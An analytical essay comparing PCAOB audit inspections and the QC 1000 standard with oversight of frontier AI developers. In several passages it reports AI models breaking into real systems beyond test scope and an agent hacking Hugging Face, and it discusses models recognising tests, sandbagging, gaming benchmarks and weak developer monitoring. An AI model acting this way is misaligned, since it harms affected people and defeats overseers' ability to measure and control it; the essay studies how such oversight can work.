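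Cade, Gunn and Vandenberg asked executives directly whether their company had committed financial statement fraud in the past five years, and none said yes. They also used a list experiment, in which people report only how many statements on a list are true, so nobody has to admit to any particular one. This gave an estimate of 12.4% (90% confidence interval: 1.2% to 23.6%).

All of these estimates need strong assumptions, as Doxey and colleagues say. They also cite Ball's objection that academics claim to spot manipulation from public data when auditors, whistle-blowers and short sellers, who know more and have more to gain, apparently can't. When the SEC wrote to companies with questions about their accounts, 6,702 company-years of letters seemed to lead to only 211 restatements. So the 41% figure is probably a poor guide to today's market. But nobody can confidently rule out a true rate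 of misstatement several times the restatement rate.

PCAOB inspectors are also badly placed to find wrong accounts, because they can't go through the company's books and have little time. Aobdia's *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality* reports that their fieldwork on an audit takes about a week on average. Doxey and colleagues find it surprising that inspectors turned up only 233 restatements when they mostly target risky audits. Given the inspectors' limits, it is at least as surprising that they turned up that many, since the companies and their auditors had let those accounts stand.

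Restatements also come late. The errors that companies eventually corrected had stood for about 18 months on average, and that average excludes errors nobody has found yet. Doxey and colleagues collected their data in March 2025, which left only about two years for people to find errors in the accounts for 2022. The recent rate may therefore be low partly because some errors haven't been found yet. Doxey and colleagues chose a long period partly because recessions and changes of management tend to expose old mistakes. That is sensible for research, but inspectors can't wait that long.

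The biggest problem is that wrong accounts would be rare even if a lot of auditing were poor, because most companies get their accounts roughly right before the auditor arrives. Suppose 1,000 companies draft accounts and 50 drafts contain a material error. Thorough auditors check half of the companies and catch 20 of the 25 errors there, while careless auditors check the other half and catch 5 of 25.

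Inspectors who reviewed every audit would fault half of them, yet 25 of the 1,000 published accounts, or 2.5%, would be wrong. If people later discovered half of those errors, the restatement rate would be about 1.3%. The accounts would be right after 480 of the 500 careless audits, so the profession could truthfully say that a deficiency rarely means wrong accounts. But the risk of wrong accounts would be 4% at the carelessly audited companies and 1% at the others. Even with no audits, 5% of the accounts would have been wrong, which just meets the textbook threshold.

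Doxey and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the audits knows how many draft financial statements contain errors. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the low error rate is due to auditors. A high deficiency rate and a low restatement rate could mean that half the profession is careless, or that inspectors fault harmless gaps in paperwork. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing whether the audits that inspectors fault are worse than the ones they pass.

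### Do the findings identify worse audits?

The evidence is that they do to some extent, and it is better for small audit firms than for large ones.

Zhang and Gunny, in *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality*, compared published inspection reports with restatements and abnormal accruals in the accounts of the inspected firms' clients. Accruals are the part of reported profit that has not yet shown up as cash, so an unusually large amount can be a sign that managers are manipulating profit. Among small firms, which the PCAOB inspects every three years, clients had higher abnormal accruals if their auditor's report listed deficiencies. They were also more likely to restate their accounts if those deficiencies were serious. For the large firms, which are inspected annually, the results conflicted, and Zhang and Gunny concluded that the reports did not distinguish good auditing from bad.

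Another version of *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality* finds a more positive overall result for the board's reports, and no evidence that the old peer reviews distinguished good auditors from bad ones. This contrast is encouraging for public inspection. But the difference between the versions suggests that the result for inspection reports depends on the method of analysis, and the version with the weaker result has the more useful detail.

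Public inspection reports don't name the clients, so studies based on them can only compare whole firms. Aobdia had confidential PCAOB data on 3,997 inspected audits from 2003 to 2012. Inspectors had issued a Part I finding (now called a Part I.A finding) in 27% of them. The probability of a finding was about 11 percentage points higher if the company later restated that year's accounts, and 7 points higher if the company had narrowly reported a profit instead of a loss. Managers have an obvious reason to inflate earnings when a company is that close to a loss.

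Inspectors' judgements are only weakly correlated with bad outcomes. On those figures, most audits of accounts that later proved wrong had passed inspection. All the public measures together explained only 6% to 15% of the variation in findings. Aobdia offers two explanations that don't fault the inspectors' judgement. Inspectors look at only parts of each audit, and the public measures reflect the quality of the company's own accounting as well as the quality of the audit. An inspection can also cause a restatement, which would make inspectors look a little better at spotting wrong accounts than they are.

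Inspectors sometimes seem to notice problems that public measures miss. Auditors issue a "going concern" warning when they doubt that a client will survive another year, and researchers had often treated these warnings as a sign of a tough, independent auditor. In Aobdia's study, however, audits with a warning were more likely to have an inspection finding. Auditors may do less work because they feel that the warning protects them from lawsuits, or the accounts of failing companies may simply be messy.

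A later study, Aobdia's *Do Practitioner Assessments Agree with Academic Proxies for Audit Quality?*, compared 15 academic measures of audit quality with the PCAOB's findings and with those of the audit firms' own internal inspections. Restatements, the client only just reporting a profit, and audit fees were significantly associated with both sets of findings. Seven other measures were associated with only one set, and five with neither. It is reassuring that regulators and firms, with different incentives, both tend to fault audits where the accounts later needed correcting, but they could share the same professional blind spots.

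*Measuring Audit Quality* (Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, 2020) tested the academic measures against alleged audit failures from 141 SEC enforcement releases and 153 shareholder lawsuits. According to Doxey and colleagues, the paper found that restatements were the strongest predictor of SEC enforcement. That supports using restatements when they exist, but it doesn't help much with errors that nobody noticed, because the SEC and the shareholders' lawyers would have missed them too.

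Some findings cover both process and outcome. *When the PCAOB Talks, Who Listens?* (Abbott, Gunny and Zhang, 2013) divides small audit firms' inspection reports into those that cited accounting errors the auditor had missed and those that cited only failings in the audit work. Clients were more likely to dismiss their auditor after a report that cited accounting errors. Clients seem to have taken those findings more seriously, though the other findings weren't necessarily trivial. If an inspector of AI developers can show that skipped work let a real problem through, the inspector should probably include this in the finding, because people are then more likely to act on it.

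### Fifteen years without a disaster

Doxey and colleagues can at least base their argument on thousands of audits a year, but AI offers far too few cases to judge developers by their worst outcomes.

Suppose five developers each operate for three years without a serious incident, meaning one that kills people or does billions of dollars of damage. If each developer had a 1% chance of such an incident each year, the probability of no serious incident in those 15 developer-years would be 0.99¹⁵, or 0.86. If the chance were 5%, it would be 0.95¹⁵, or 0.46.

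At an annual risk of 5% each, five developers would have a serious incident about every four years, and at 1% about every 20 years. But a clean record is less than twice as likely at the lower risk, so someone who first thought the two risks equally plausible should end up only 65% confident in the lower one. It would take about 73 clean developer-years, or more than 12 years for six developers, before a clean record was 20 times as likely at 1% as at 5%.

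Even that is optimistic, because the calculation assumes constant risk. Models are getting more capable, so a clean year with an older model is weaker evidence about the next one. Some serious incidents, such as the theft of a model, could also go unnoticed. If people noticed only half of all serious incidents, the chance of an apparently clean record would be 0.93 at a 1% risk and 0.68 at 5%, making the two risk levels even harder to tell apart.

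The absence of a disaster so far is very weak evidence that an AI developer is safe. This is the strongest reason to inspect process in AI, and it holds even if process findings aren't especially accurate. They only need to be better evidence than an outcome record that provides almost no information until a disaster happens.

### METR's review of Anthropic

A real example shows how process and outcome can diverge in AI. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the risks from the company's models as of July 15. The section on misalignment bases its case on several claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm from certain kinds of misalignment. Anthropic also lists weaknesses in the case, including that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

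METR's staff reviewed the section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

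In audit terms, this is close to a Part I.A finding on accounts that are probably right. Anthropic reached a conclusion that METR shares, but without enough evidence to support it. Anthropic's own work also tends to remove the reason for the good result, because the company is trying to build more capable models. Tilden's accounts can stay accurate for years under a careless auditor if its managers are honest, but it would be unwise to rely on their honesty if Tilden replaced them every few months.

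The comparison has a limit, because METR's "low" is a judgement about risk, not an outcome. A company can eventually recount its stock, but nobody can check the true level of risk on July 15. METR also judged the quality of Anthropic's argument, and that judgement is probably firmer.

METR's access was also limited. It called its October review "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted parts of the review. Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions, but a reviewer who needs the company's permission to publish is in a much weaker position than the PCAOB.

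METR had more data for a November review of the risk from AI systems automating AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If so, a process designed to give advance notice had failed to give it. The failure probably did no harm, and it is best to find such failures before they do.

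A more basic objection is that AI has no proven process to inspect. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing and verifying is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Developers report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them. Auditors know that counting the stock in a warehouse is a good way to check whether it exists, whereas an AI inspector could confirm that a developer ran every test in its framework without learning whether the tests work.

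This is a good argument against treating a completed checklist as proof of safety, but a weaker one against reviews like METR's, in which reviewers check whether the evidence supports the conclusion. A reviewer can find a gap in an argument without knowing how to fill it. METR (2026) had done much the same in March, when it found Anthropic's evidence in an earlier report on sabotage mostly clear but criticized the strength of the reasoning in several places.

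### Learning from incidents and near misses

Disasters are too rare to learn from and would be a terrible way to learn. Smaller incidents and near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but didn't) happen more often. They can also be counted against a known number of cases, which the public record of disasters doesn't provide.

The best example comes from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. If the runs were independent, the true rate under those conditions was probably between 11% and 35%, a far more precise estimate than 15 quiet developer-years can give. But the testers had deliberately given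 the model internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off, so the 21% is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

Counts of incidents depend heavily on who looks for them. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and reported three cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed some transcripts, which staff came across in August while gathering material for METR. In them, staff found a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found nothing else as bad.

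An incident went unnoticed for about seven months at a company that had every record it needed to find it, and preparing for an outside review helped bring it to light. A company that had searched less would have reported fewer incidents and looked safer. The same problem affects the breaches of independence rules that audit firms report about themselves. If a regulator collects incident counts, its inspectors need to check how each developer searches for incidents, which is a question about process.

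Someone also has to decide what caused an incident. All four break-ins happened in tests built by the same outside partner, after a configuration mistake connected the models to the internet. They could be counted as four failures or as one failure with four results. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to poor operational security and two problems with the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Yet in a letter to Congress, later walked back, Anthropic called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", according to a critic's list reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). A company that blames the configuration will fix the configuration and may leave the model unchanged.

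Incidents do have the advantage of getting more attention than process findings. After one of its agents hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI said in August that it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems (X-Risk Daily, *X-Risk Weekly*, 2026). A finding about thin documentation would be unlikely to have that effect.

Developers also know about lapses that led to no known harm. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several that Anthropic disclosed in August. In one, AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without restrictions or monitoring. In another, Anthropic trained a model directly on misaligned behavior during a production run. These lapses resemble an auditor's failure to visit a warehouse to check for furniture that turned out to be there.

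On their own, such disclosures mostly show that a company is willing to disclose. They would be much more useful if a regulator collected them from every developer, along with records of incidents and some measure of how much testing and use took place. Researchers could then check, roughly as Aobdia did for audits, whether the lapses that inspectors care about go along with more incidents. Inspectors could stop spending time on any lapses that don't.

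## Inspecting single pieces of work and inspecting the whole quality system

Marlow Reed's failure to visit five of Tilden's six warehouses could have been one person's mistake, or the firm could have a bonus scheme that makes skipping warehouses profitable. An inspector who reads the Tilden file can see that nobody visited the five warehouses, but will struggle to tell why. If the inspector instead studies the firm's pay, training and rules, they might find the bonus scheme without learning that anyone had skipped a warehouse.

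PCAOB inspectors examine both individual audits and the firm's quality control system, although the board's chairman, Logothetis, has said that they test the system fairly little. The board now wants to focus more on the system. Anyone designing inspections of AI developers faces a similar choice between examining individual releases and examining how a company manages safety in general.

### Design, implementation and operation

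Suppose Marlow Reed requires a stock specialist to approve the plan for every stock count at a retailer. This rule can fail in three ways.

The rule could be badly designed. If the specialist sees only the plan, and audit teams drop warehouses later when they run short of time, the rule won't help even if everyone obeys it. The firm could also fail to implement the rule, for instance by announcing it and never appointing any specialists. Or the rule could fail in operation, for instance if the specialists approve 40 plans in an afternoon without reading them.

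An inspector can judge the design mostly by reading and thinking, and can check implementation by asking who the specialists are. To test operation, the inspector has to take a sample of approvals and see what happened in those audits. A good inspection of the system therefore still involves looking at single audits, but the inspector is checking whether the specialist's approval made any difference.

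Inspecting the whole quality system is attractive because fixing one fault in it can improve hundreds of audits. In remarks published as the PCAOB's *Supplemental Request for Comment*, Logothetis argued in June 2026 that the board's oversight had been "largely reactive", and that faults in single audits often come from understaffing, gaps in training or leaders who don't put quality first.

### What QC 1000 requires

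The PCAOB's new quality control standard, QC 1000, replaces rules that the accounting profession's own association wrote and the board took over in 2003 as a stopgap. About 40% of the listed-company audits the PCAOB reviewed in 2022 lacked enough evidence for the auditor's opinion, which the board cited as one sign of weak quality control systems when it adopted QC 1000 (PCAOB, 2024).

The PCAOB's *QC 1000, A Firm's System of Quality Control* requires an audit firm to have reasonable assurance that its people follow the professional and legal rules on every engagement, and that every report it issues complies with them. The firm breaks this goal into quality objectives, many of which the standard lists. At least once a year, it identifies the risks to each objective and rates them as if it had no safeguards. It then designs "quality responses" to reduce each risk to an appropriately low level.

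At Marlow Reed, one objective might be that teams gather enough evidence, and one risk might be that partners under budget pressure skip warehouses. The specialist's approval and a change to the bonus scheme are both responses to that risk. The standard prescribes neither response, but it does require the firm to hold its leaders accountable for quality, including through their pay.

The system has eight components: risk assessment, leadership, ethics and independence, the choice of clients, the performance of engagements, resources, communication, and monitoring and remediation. Under monitoring and remediation, the firm must inspect at least one finished engagement by each partner who leads them, normally within three years and with some unpredictability. A firm with more than 100 listed clients must also monitor audits that are still in progress. Firms can't substitute PCAOB inspections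 for their own monitoring, and their staff generally can't monitor their own work.

When the firm finds a deficiency in its system, it must look for the root cause, fix it, and test whether the fix works. Each year it must conclude whether the system is effective. The 2024 text allowed three conclusions: effective, effective except for some unfixed deficiencies, or not effective. The firm's chief executive and the person who runs the system certify a report to the PCAOB on Form QC, which the public can't read.

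### Delays and amendments

The board adopted QC 1000 in May 2024, and the SEC approved it that September, to take effect in December 2025. In August 2025, the PCAOB (2025) postponed it to December 15, 2026. The board proposed amendments on June 9, 2026, after firms had complained about the cost and difficulty of complying. Its release, the PCAOB's *Supplemental Request for Comment* (2026), reports that most commenters wanted a standard closer to the international one, while investor groups warned the board not to use the delay as an excuse for a broad rewrite.

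The PCAOB (2026) adopted the amendments on September 9, and the SEC approved them on November 2 (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*). The amended standard still takes effect on December 15, 2026 (Prickett, 2026, *QC 1000 amendments approved a month before new accounting quality regulation*). A firm doesn't have to evaluate its system until it has been under the standard for five months, and it then has 60 days from its evaluation date to file Form QC (PCAOB, *Quality Control*). The first compulsory evaluations therefore can't fall before mid-May 2027, and nobody yet knows how candid firms will be in them.

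Some of the amendments only cut paperwork. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the firms, had objected that keeping all records of the system for seven years was costly (CAQ, 2026), and the board reduced the period to five. The amendments also bring the wording of the yearly conclusions closer to that of other standards.

Another change limits when a firm that finds a deficiency in one audit must check its others. Under the 2024 text, a firm that found any deficiency in one engagement had to consider whether others had the same problem. It now has to do so only if the deficiency left, or could leave, a conclusion without enough evidence, or could make the overall conclusion wrong. If Marlow Reed discovers the unvisited warehouses, it must still ask whether teams on other audits skipped theirs, but it usually needn't look further if it discovers a late form. This seems a sensible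 way to save work, provided the firm grades its own deficiencies honestly.

The most contested amendment removed the 2024 text's requirement that each firm with more than 100 listed clients have at least one independent reviewer assess the main judgments in its yearly self-evaluation. Ho reports in *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism* that Logothetis doubted this review would work, because the firm would choose and pay the reviewer and could dismiss them. Jeffrey Mahoney, of the board's Investor Advisory Group, had argued that some independent challenge was critical. George Botic, a board member, voted for the amendments but was disappointed by this one. The board had considered keeping the reviewer for the five firms that audit more than 500 listed companies, and Botic doubted that the cost would be a burden for them.

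Logothetis identified a real weakness, but it is a better reason for letting someone else control the reviewer's appointment than for having no reviewer. Logothetis accepted that a real safeguard would need this, but thought it would be hard to arrange at private firms. The White House accord's external auditors have the same weakness.

### The staff's plan to let risk set the scope

If firms document and test their own systems, inspectors could use that work to decide how much checking to do themselves. PCAOB staff outlined how this could work in a 2026 slide deck, *Modernizing PCAOB Inspections*, prepared for discussion with an outside council. The board let them share the slides but has not adopted the plan. In June, Logothetis hoped to pilot inspections focused on quality control in 2027 and roll them out fully in 2028.

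The inspectors would first rate each firm's risk to decide how much work to do there. They would consider how complex its clients are, how it pays and promotes people, its staff turnover, the results of its own monitoring, and outside signals such as lawsuits, restatements and short sellers' reports. They would then read the main documents about the firm's quality system and test "key controls", probably including those over AI use, client acceptance, independence, training and workload.

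| | Lower-risk firm | Higher-risk firm |
|---|---|---|
| Engagements reviewed, if the PCAOB inspects the firm every year | 10 to 25 | 25 to 60 |
| Engagements reviewed, if it inspects every three years | 1 to 5 | 1 to 10 |
| Controls tested | Key controls, with a smaller sample | Key controls and others where inspectors see a risk, with a larger sample |
| Reliance on the firm's own tests | Allowed, if inspectors repeat some of them | Not allowed |

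The engagement numbers cover traditional reviews of audits chosen at random. In both groups, inspectors would also review audits chosen for their risk, and others to test the key controls. The staff gave no numbers for these additional reviews, so the plan may not reduce the total number of reviews. At Deloitte in 2025, only 12 of the 64 audits reviewed were chosen at random.

The size of the random sample still matters, because a firm's risk rating could be wrong. Suppose a tenth of a firm's audits are deficient. Ten random reviews would find nothing wrong about 35% of the time, 25 reviews about 7% of the time, and 60 reviews about 0.18% of the time.

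The process could also become circular. A firm whose internal monitoring finds few problems, perhaps because the firm doesn't look very hard, could get a lower risk rating. Inspectors would then review fewer of its audits and rely on the same internal monitoring. They would probably find less, which could keep the rating low because it depends partly on past inspection results. The staff's plan offers some protection, since inspectors would repeat some of the firm's tests and watch for outside signals. But the staff also asked the council, "Is independent testing necessary?" The answer should be yes, because of this risk of circularity.

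Timing is a smaller problem. In one of the staff's examples, the PCAOB stops gathering material for an inspection on August 31, and a firm evaluates its quality system a month later. The firm's report arrives in late November, so it can only inform the next inspection, by which time much of it will be out of date.

### Do weak systems produce weak audits?

The case for inspecting systems assumes that a better system leads to better audits. The best evidence is *The Economic Consequences of Audit Firms' Quality Control System Deficiencies* (Aobdia, 2020), which used the PCAOB's findings about firms' systems, most of which the public never sees. It found that firms with more quality control deficiencies did worse audits. The link came mainly from deficiencies in "performance", meaning how the firm's people carry out audits.

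Organization-level deficiencies, such as a poor tone at the top or a poor audit method, had a different effect. Larger firms with more of them spent more hours on each audit and so earned less per hour. Aobdia also found signs that failing to fix deficiencies made firms' audits worse.

In a version of the paper on the PCAOB's website, Aobdia suggests that the two kinds of deficiency have different causes. Firms with performance deficiencies seem not to put enough effort into their audits, which Aobdia calls "shirking". Firms with organizational deficiencies put in plenty of effort but waste some of it. This version links both kinds to worse audits, whereas the published version links worse audits mainly to performance deficiencies. The link with performance deficiencies is less surprising than it sounds, because inspectors probably infer many of them from bad audits.

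A conference paper on KPMG seems to point the other way. In January 2019, the PCAOB published Part II criticisms from its 2014 and 2015 reports on KPMG, because the firm had persistently failed to fix firm-wide problems. Mullinnix, Cao and colleagues compared KPMG's audits from the period of those criticisms with audits by the other Big Four firms, and found no significant difference in quality. They also found that KPMG was more likely to lose clients afterwards, and that the clients who stayed paid higher audit fees, probably because KPMG was spending money to fix the problems.

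Both results could be right. KPMG's persistent problems were organizational, and Aobdia's published results tie organizational problems more to wasted hours than to bad audits. Perhaps KPMG's teams made up for a poorly run firm by working harder. If so, the firm's quality system was failing in a way that inspecting single audits wouldn't reveal until the teams got tired or the budget ran out.

Another possibility is that KPMG's rivals also received many Part II criticisms but fixed the problems in time to keep the criticisms secret. Comparing one firm with three others is also a weak test, and public measures of audit quality are crude enough to hide a moderate gap. The KPMG result is therefore a reason to doubt that organizational criticisms predict bad audits in the short run, but it does little to undermine Aobdia's finding about performance.

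### Regulating management, and the danger of ritual

QC 1000 requires each firm to find its own risks and decide how to deal with them. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer set out the theory behind such rules in a 2003 article, *Management-Based Regulation*. Under this kind of regulation, a factory must study its own hazards, write a plan for controlling them, and follow it. A regulator could instead tell the factory which filter to fit, or limit how much smoke leaves the chimney and let the factory decide how to meet the limit. American rules for food processors are management-based. They require processors to identify the points where contamination could get in and monitor them.

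Coglianese and Lazer think this approach suits industries in which firms differ a lot and results are hard to measure. No single required safeguard would suit all the firms, and a limit on results is useless if nobody can measure them. Frontier AI fits both conditions fairly well. Developers build different models with different safeguards, and a few years without a disaster are very little evidence of how large the risk is.

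Coglianese and Lazer recognize that a regulator without the knowledge to prescribe methods or measure results may also be unable to tell a good plan from a bad one. The PCAOB can at least judge each audit against its written standards, but an AI inspector would often have only the developer's own plan.

In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, argued that auditors in many fields had moved from examining work to examining the systems that are supposed to control it. In his account, organizations respond by building systems that are easy to audit. They produce policies, committees and signatures, the auditor confirms that these exist, and people feel reassured without knowing whether the work is any good.

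The credit agency Equifax, which hackers breached in 2017, had a similar problem. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) points out that Equifax had documented risk registers and incident-handling policies. But it had also left known vulnerabilities unpatched, and the hackers used them.

Defenders of system inspection can reply that Power's objection applies mostly to inspections that check a system's design and implementation but not its operation. An inspector testing operation at Equifax, for example, would ask for a list of known vulnerabilities and check how many remained unpatched. Defenders can also argue that reading single files doesn't stop inspection from becoming a ritual, because an audit team can fill a file with impressive paperwork too.

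The audit evidence partly supports both sides. Aobdia's results suggest that findings about systems are informative, since they are associated with worse audits. But findings about how people did the work have the clearest link to bad audits, and findings about organization have a weaker one. This is roughly what Power would expect, and it suggests that an inspector should be suspicious of any conclusion about a system that isn't based on examples of the system at work.

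### One release at Brackwater

An AI developer's closest equivalent to an audit engagement is a single release decision and the evidence for it. The equivalent of an audit firm's quality control system is the developer's safety management system, which includes its policies, roles, tests, records and internal checks.

Suppose Brackwater has a new model called Heron. Brackwater's safety framework has a threshold for attacks on power grids. If a model completes at least 10 of 40 simulated attacks, Brackwater must add a filter that blocks requests for help with such attacks, and a safety committee must approve the release.

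On March 2, the test team finds that Heron completes seven of the 40. Over the next three weeks, engineers train Heron further to make it better at long tasks. The release software displays a warning that the model has changed since the test, which a manager dismisses. On March 24, the head of safety signs a form stating that Heron is below the threshold, and two days later Brackwater releases Heron without the filter.

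An inspector reviewing this release would compare the dates of the test and the last training run. Brackwater tested one version of Heron and released another, so it didn't have enough evidence that the released version was below the threshold. This is a process finding much like a Part I.A finding, and it stands even if a new test gives seven again.

The inspector would have trouble explaining the mistake from the Heron file alone, and might put it down to one careless manager. The inspector also wouldn't learn from the file that 300 of Brackwater's engineers had been using an early version of Heron since January, before anyone had tested it. Brackwater makes no release decision about internal use, so it creates no file on that use.

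Suppose another inspector examines the safety management system instead. Brackwater's policy of testing the version it releases is well designed. Brackwater has also implemented the policy, since the software that compares versions exists and works. An inspector who stopped there would find no fault with the system while Heron was on sale.

An inspector who went on to test how the system worked in practice would ask for every warning in the past year and find that managers had dismissed 11 out of 12. Repeating the grid test takes nine days, and the product team's schedule never leaves that long between the last training run and the launch. Finding this scheduling problem is much more useful than finding one careless manager, because it will also affect the next model. The inspector could also ask who uses unreleased models, and would learn about the 300 engineers. But an inspector who examined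 only a small sample of warnings might miss Heron's and not realize that a model already in use needs retesting.

Both inspectors could miss a bad test. The 40 simulated attacks may be nothing like real attacks, or Heron may recognize the simulation and hold back. Brackwater could then test the right version, heed every warning, keep perfect records and still release a dangerous model. Someone would have to test Heron independently, or at least question the test's design, to discover the flaw.

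A large audit firm does hundreds of audits, so PCAOB staff have to choose between reviewing more engagements and doing more testing of the firm's quality system. Brackwater makes so few releases that an inspector can do both, reading every file and using the files as examples when testing the system.

### What internal audit could add

An outside inspector visits occasionally, but Brackwater makes safety decisions every day. Many large companies have an internal audit team to cover the time between visits. The team examines how the company manages risk, and it reports to the board of directors so that it doesn't depend on the managers it is checking. At an AI developer, such a team would do roughly what QC 1000 calls monitoring.

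Developers are under some pressure to set up such teams. The White House accord calls for one at each company by December 31. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI are also expected to make the board, or an equivalent body, responsible for assurance about how they manage systemic risk. Gomez and colleagues, who worked on their proposal at the non-profit Arcadia Impact, wrote it partly to help companies do this.

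They describe three kinds of internal audit, and each would catch something different at Brackwater. An audit of the model would test whether the grid test measures real ability and whether the filter works. It examines the danger most directly, but it needs scarce experts and its findings go out of date quickly. An audit of the controls around the model would cover monitoring, security and who has access to unreleased versions, so it should find the 300 engineers. It can show whether Brackwater would notice an attack, but not how capable Heron is. An audit of governance would examine who may dismiss a warning and whether the head of safety can delay a launch. This is the cheapest kind and its findings stay valid longest, but it is also the easiest to satisfy with paperwork, as at Equifax.

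The three kinds need different timetables. Gomez and colleagues think a yearly audit is enough for governance and for stable controls. They cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a yearly audit of model tests could be three releases behind. For areas that change quickly, they suggest audits every three or six months when something has gone wrong, rapid reviews lasting six to eight weeks, and continuous automated checks. With an automated check, Brackwater's board could have learned about the dismissed warnings after the second or third one.

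On staffing, they favor a chief auditor inside the company who brings in outside specialists. An in-house team knows the company and can see secrets without sending them anywhere, but outsiders may think the company is just assessing itself. A contractor looks more independent but may want to sell the company other services, and would have to take sensitive material outside. The mixed arrangement lets the company keep its most sensitive material with its own auditors, but the outside specialists then have to take some answers on trust. When METR reviewed Anthropic's analysis of the risk of sabotage by its models in 2025, it relied mainly on Anthropic's answers about its assumptions and mostly did not inspect the underlying evidence.

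An internal auditor who used to work on safety may also have to check a system they helped to build, and Gomez and colleagues want a cooling-off period to prevent this. That wouldn't remove the deeper problem that an internal auditor's salary and shares come from the company. A state inspector could reasonably use the auditor's work to decide where to look, and could repeat a sample of the tests to check the results. If the internal auditors had reported that Brackwater always tests the version it releases, an inspector could show they were wrong just by checking the dates in the Heron file.

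## Selection, severity grades and deficiency rates

PCAOB inspectors issued Part I.A findings on 20% of the Big Four audits they reviewed in 2024 and on 8% of those they reviewed in 2025. The firms' audits may have become much better in a year, but the rate also depends on which audits the inspectors chose and how strict they were. An AI regulator that published a similar rate would have trouble explaining changes in it for the same reasons.

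### Risk-based and random selection

Suppose Marlow Reed does 300 audits a year. Sixty are risky, because the client is in trouble or has complicated accounts, and 30% of these are deficient. The other 240 are simpler, and 5% of them are deficient. That makes 30 deficient audits, or 10% of the total.

The inspectors review 48 of the risky audits and 12 drawn at random from the full list. If they miss nothing, they will on average find about 16 deficient audits out of 60, a deficiency rate of 26%. That rate is accurate for the audits they reviewed, but it is more than twice the rate for all Marlow Reed's audits. The rate inspectors find would rise if they got better at spotting risky audits, even if Marlow Reed's work stayed the same.

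Choosing audits by risk is still a sensible way to find bad ones. In this example, it finds a deficient audit about once every three reviews, while random selection finds one every ten. Random selection is useful because it can catch problems where nobody thought to look and allows an estimate for the whole firm, though 12 reviews is a small sample for that estimate.

The real inspections have a similar mix. In 2025 the PCAOB inspected 64 audits at each Big Four firm, of which 48 were picked for risk and the rest were picked at random or by the target team. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026) and the matching reports on PricewaterhouseCoopers, KPMG and Deloitte give the number of Part I.A audits that were picked for risk. Adding up the counts for the four firms gives separate Part I.A rates for the audits picked for risk and for the rest.

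| Inspection year | Deficient audits among those picked for risk | Deficient audits among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 47 of 171 (27%) | 12 of 59 (20%) |
| 2024 | 45 of 192 (23%) | 5 of 63 (8%) |
| 2025 | 19 of 192 (10%) | 1 of 64 (2%) |

Over the three years, inspectors faulted 20% of the audits they picked for risk and 10% of the others, so picking by risk seems to find more problems. The last column is the closest available estimate of the rate for Big Four audits in general, but it is rough. The reports don't separate the random picks from the target team's, and inspectors mostly look at the riskier parts of any audit they review. The column also covers few audits. Even if all 64 in 2025 had been picked at random, one deficient audit would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 8%.

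The PCAOB could give the public a better estimate by publishing the results of its random reviews separately. It already has the data.

### Predicting which audits inspectors will pick

The PCAOB doesn't publish the details of how it judges risk, since auditors could exploit them. *Deciphering the PCAOB Inspection Process*, by Aobdia, Li, Ramesh and Shen, inferred some of them from the SEC's logs of the computers that open company filings on its website. The researchers identified which of those computers belonged to the PCAOB.

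George Mason University's *Peeking behind the PCAOB's curtain* (2025), an article about the study, reports that the dataset has 46,101 observations from 2007 to 2016. For audit firms that the PCAOB inspects every three years, searches rose by 61% to 132% in inspection years, which suggests that the searches track inspections. The researchers could also check their method against 40 KPMG clients whose names became public at a criminal trial over leaked inspection lists.

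PCAOB staff searched more after public events such as a restatement, a bankruptcy, a change of auditor or the departure of a chief financial officer. A chief executive's departure didn't seem to make a difference. The largest companies came up almost every year. The researchers then built a model using only public data, and its predictions for Big Four clients closely matched the actual inspections.

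They argue that the PCAOB relies too much on conspicuous events that already signal a poor audit, perhaps because missing an obvious case would be politically damaging. The inspections their model inferred were not associated with future restatements, although the overall intensity of searching modestly predicted them. This is some evidence that selection is backward-looking. It isn't conclusive, because an auditor who expects an inspection after the finance chief leaves may take more care, which would weaken any link with later restatements. The data also end in 2016, and the PCAOB may select audits differently now.

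If academics can predict from public data which audits inspectors will choose, audit firms presumably can too. Inspectors who choose the audits a firm expects will see its most careful work. Risk-based selection therefore biases the deficiency rate upward by over-representing a firm's hardest audits, but may also bias it downward because those are the audits the firm prepared for inspection.

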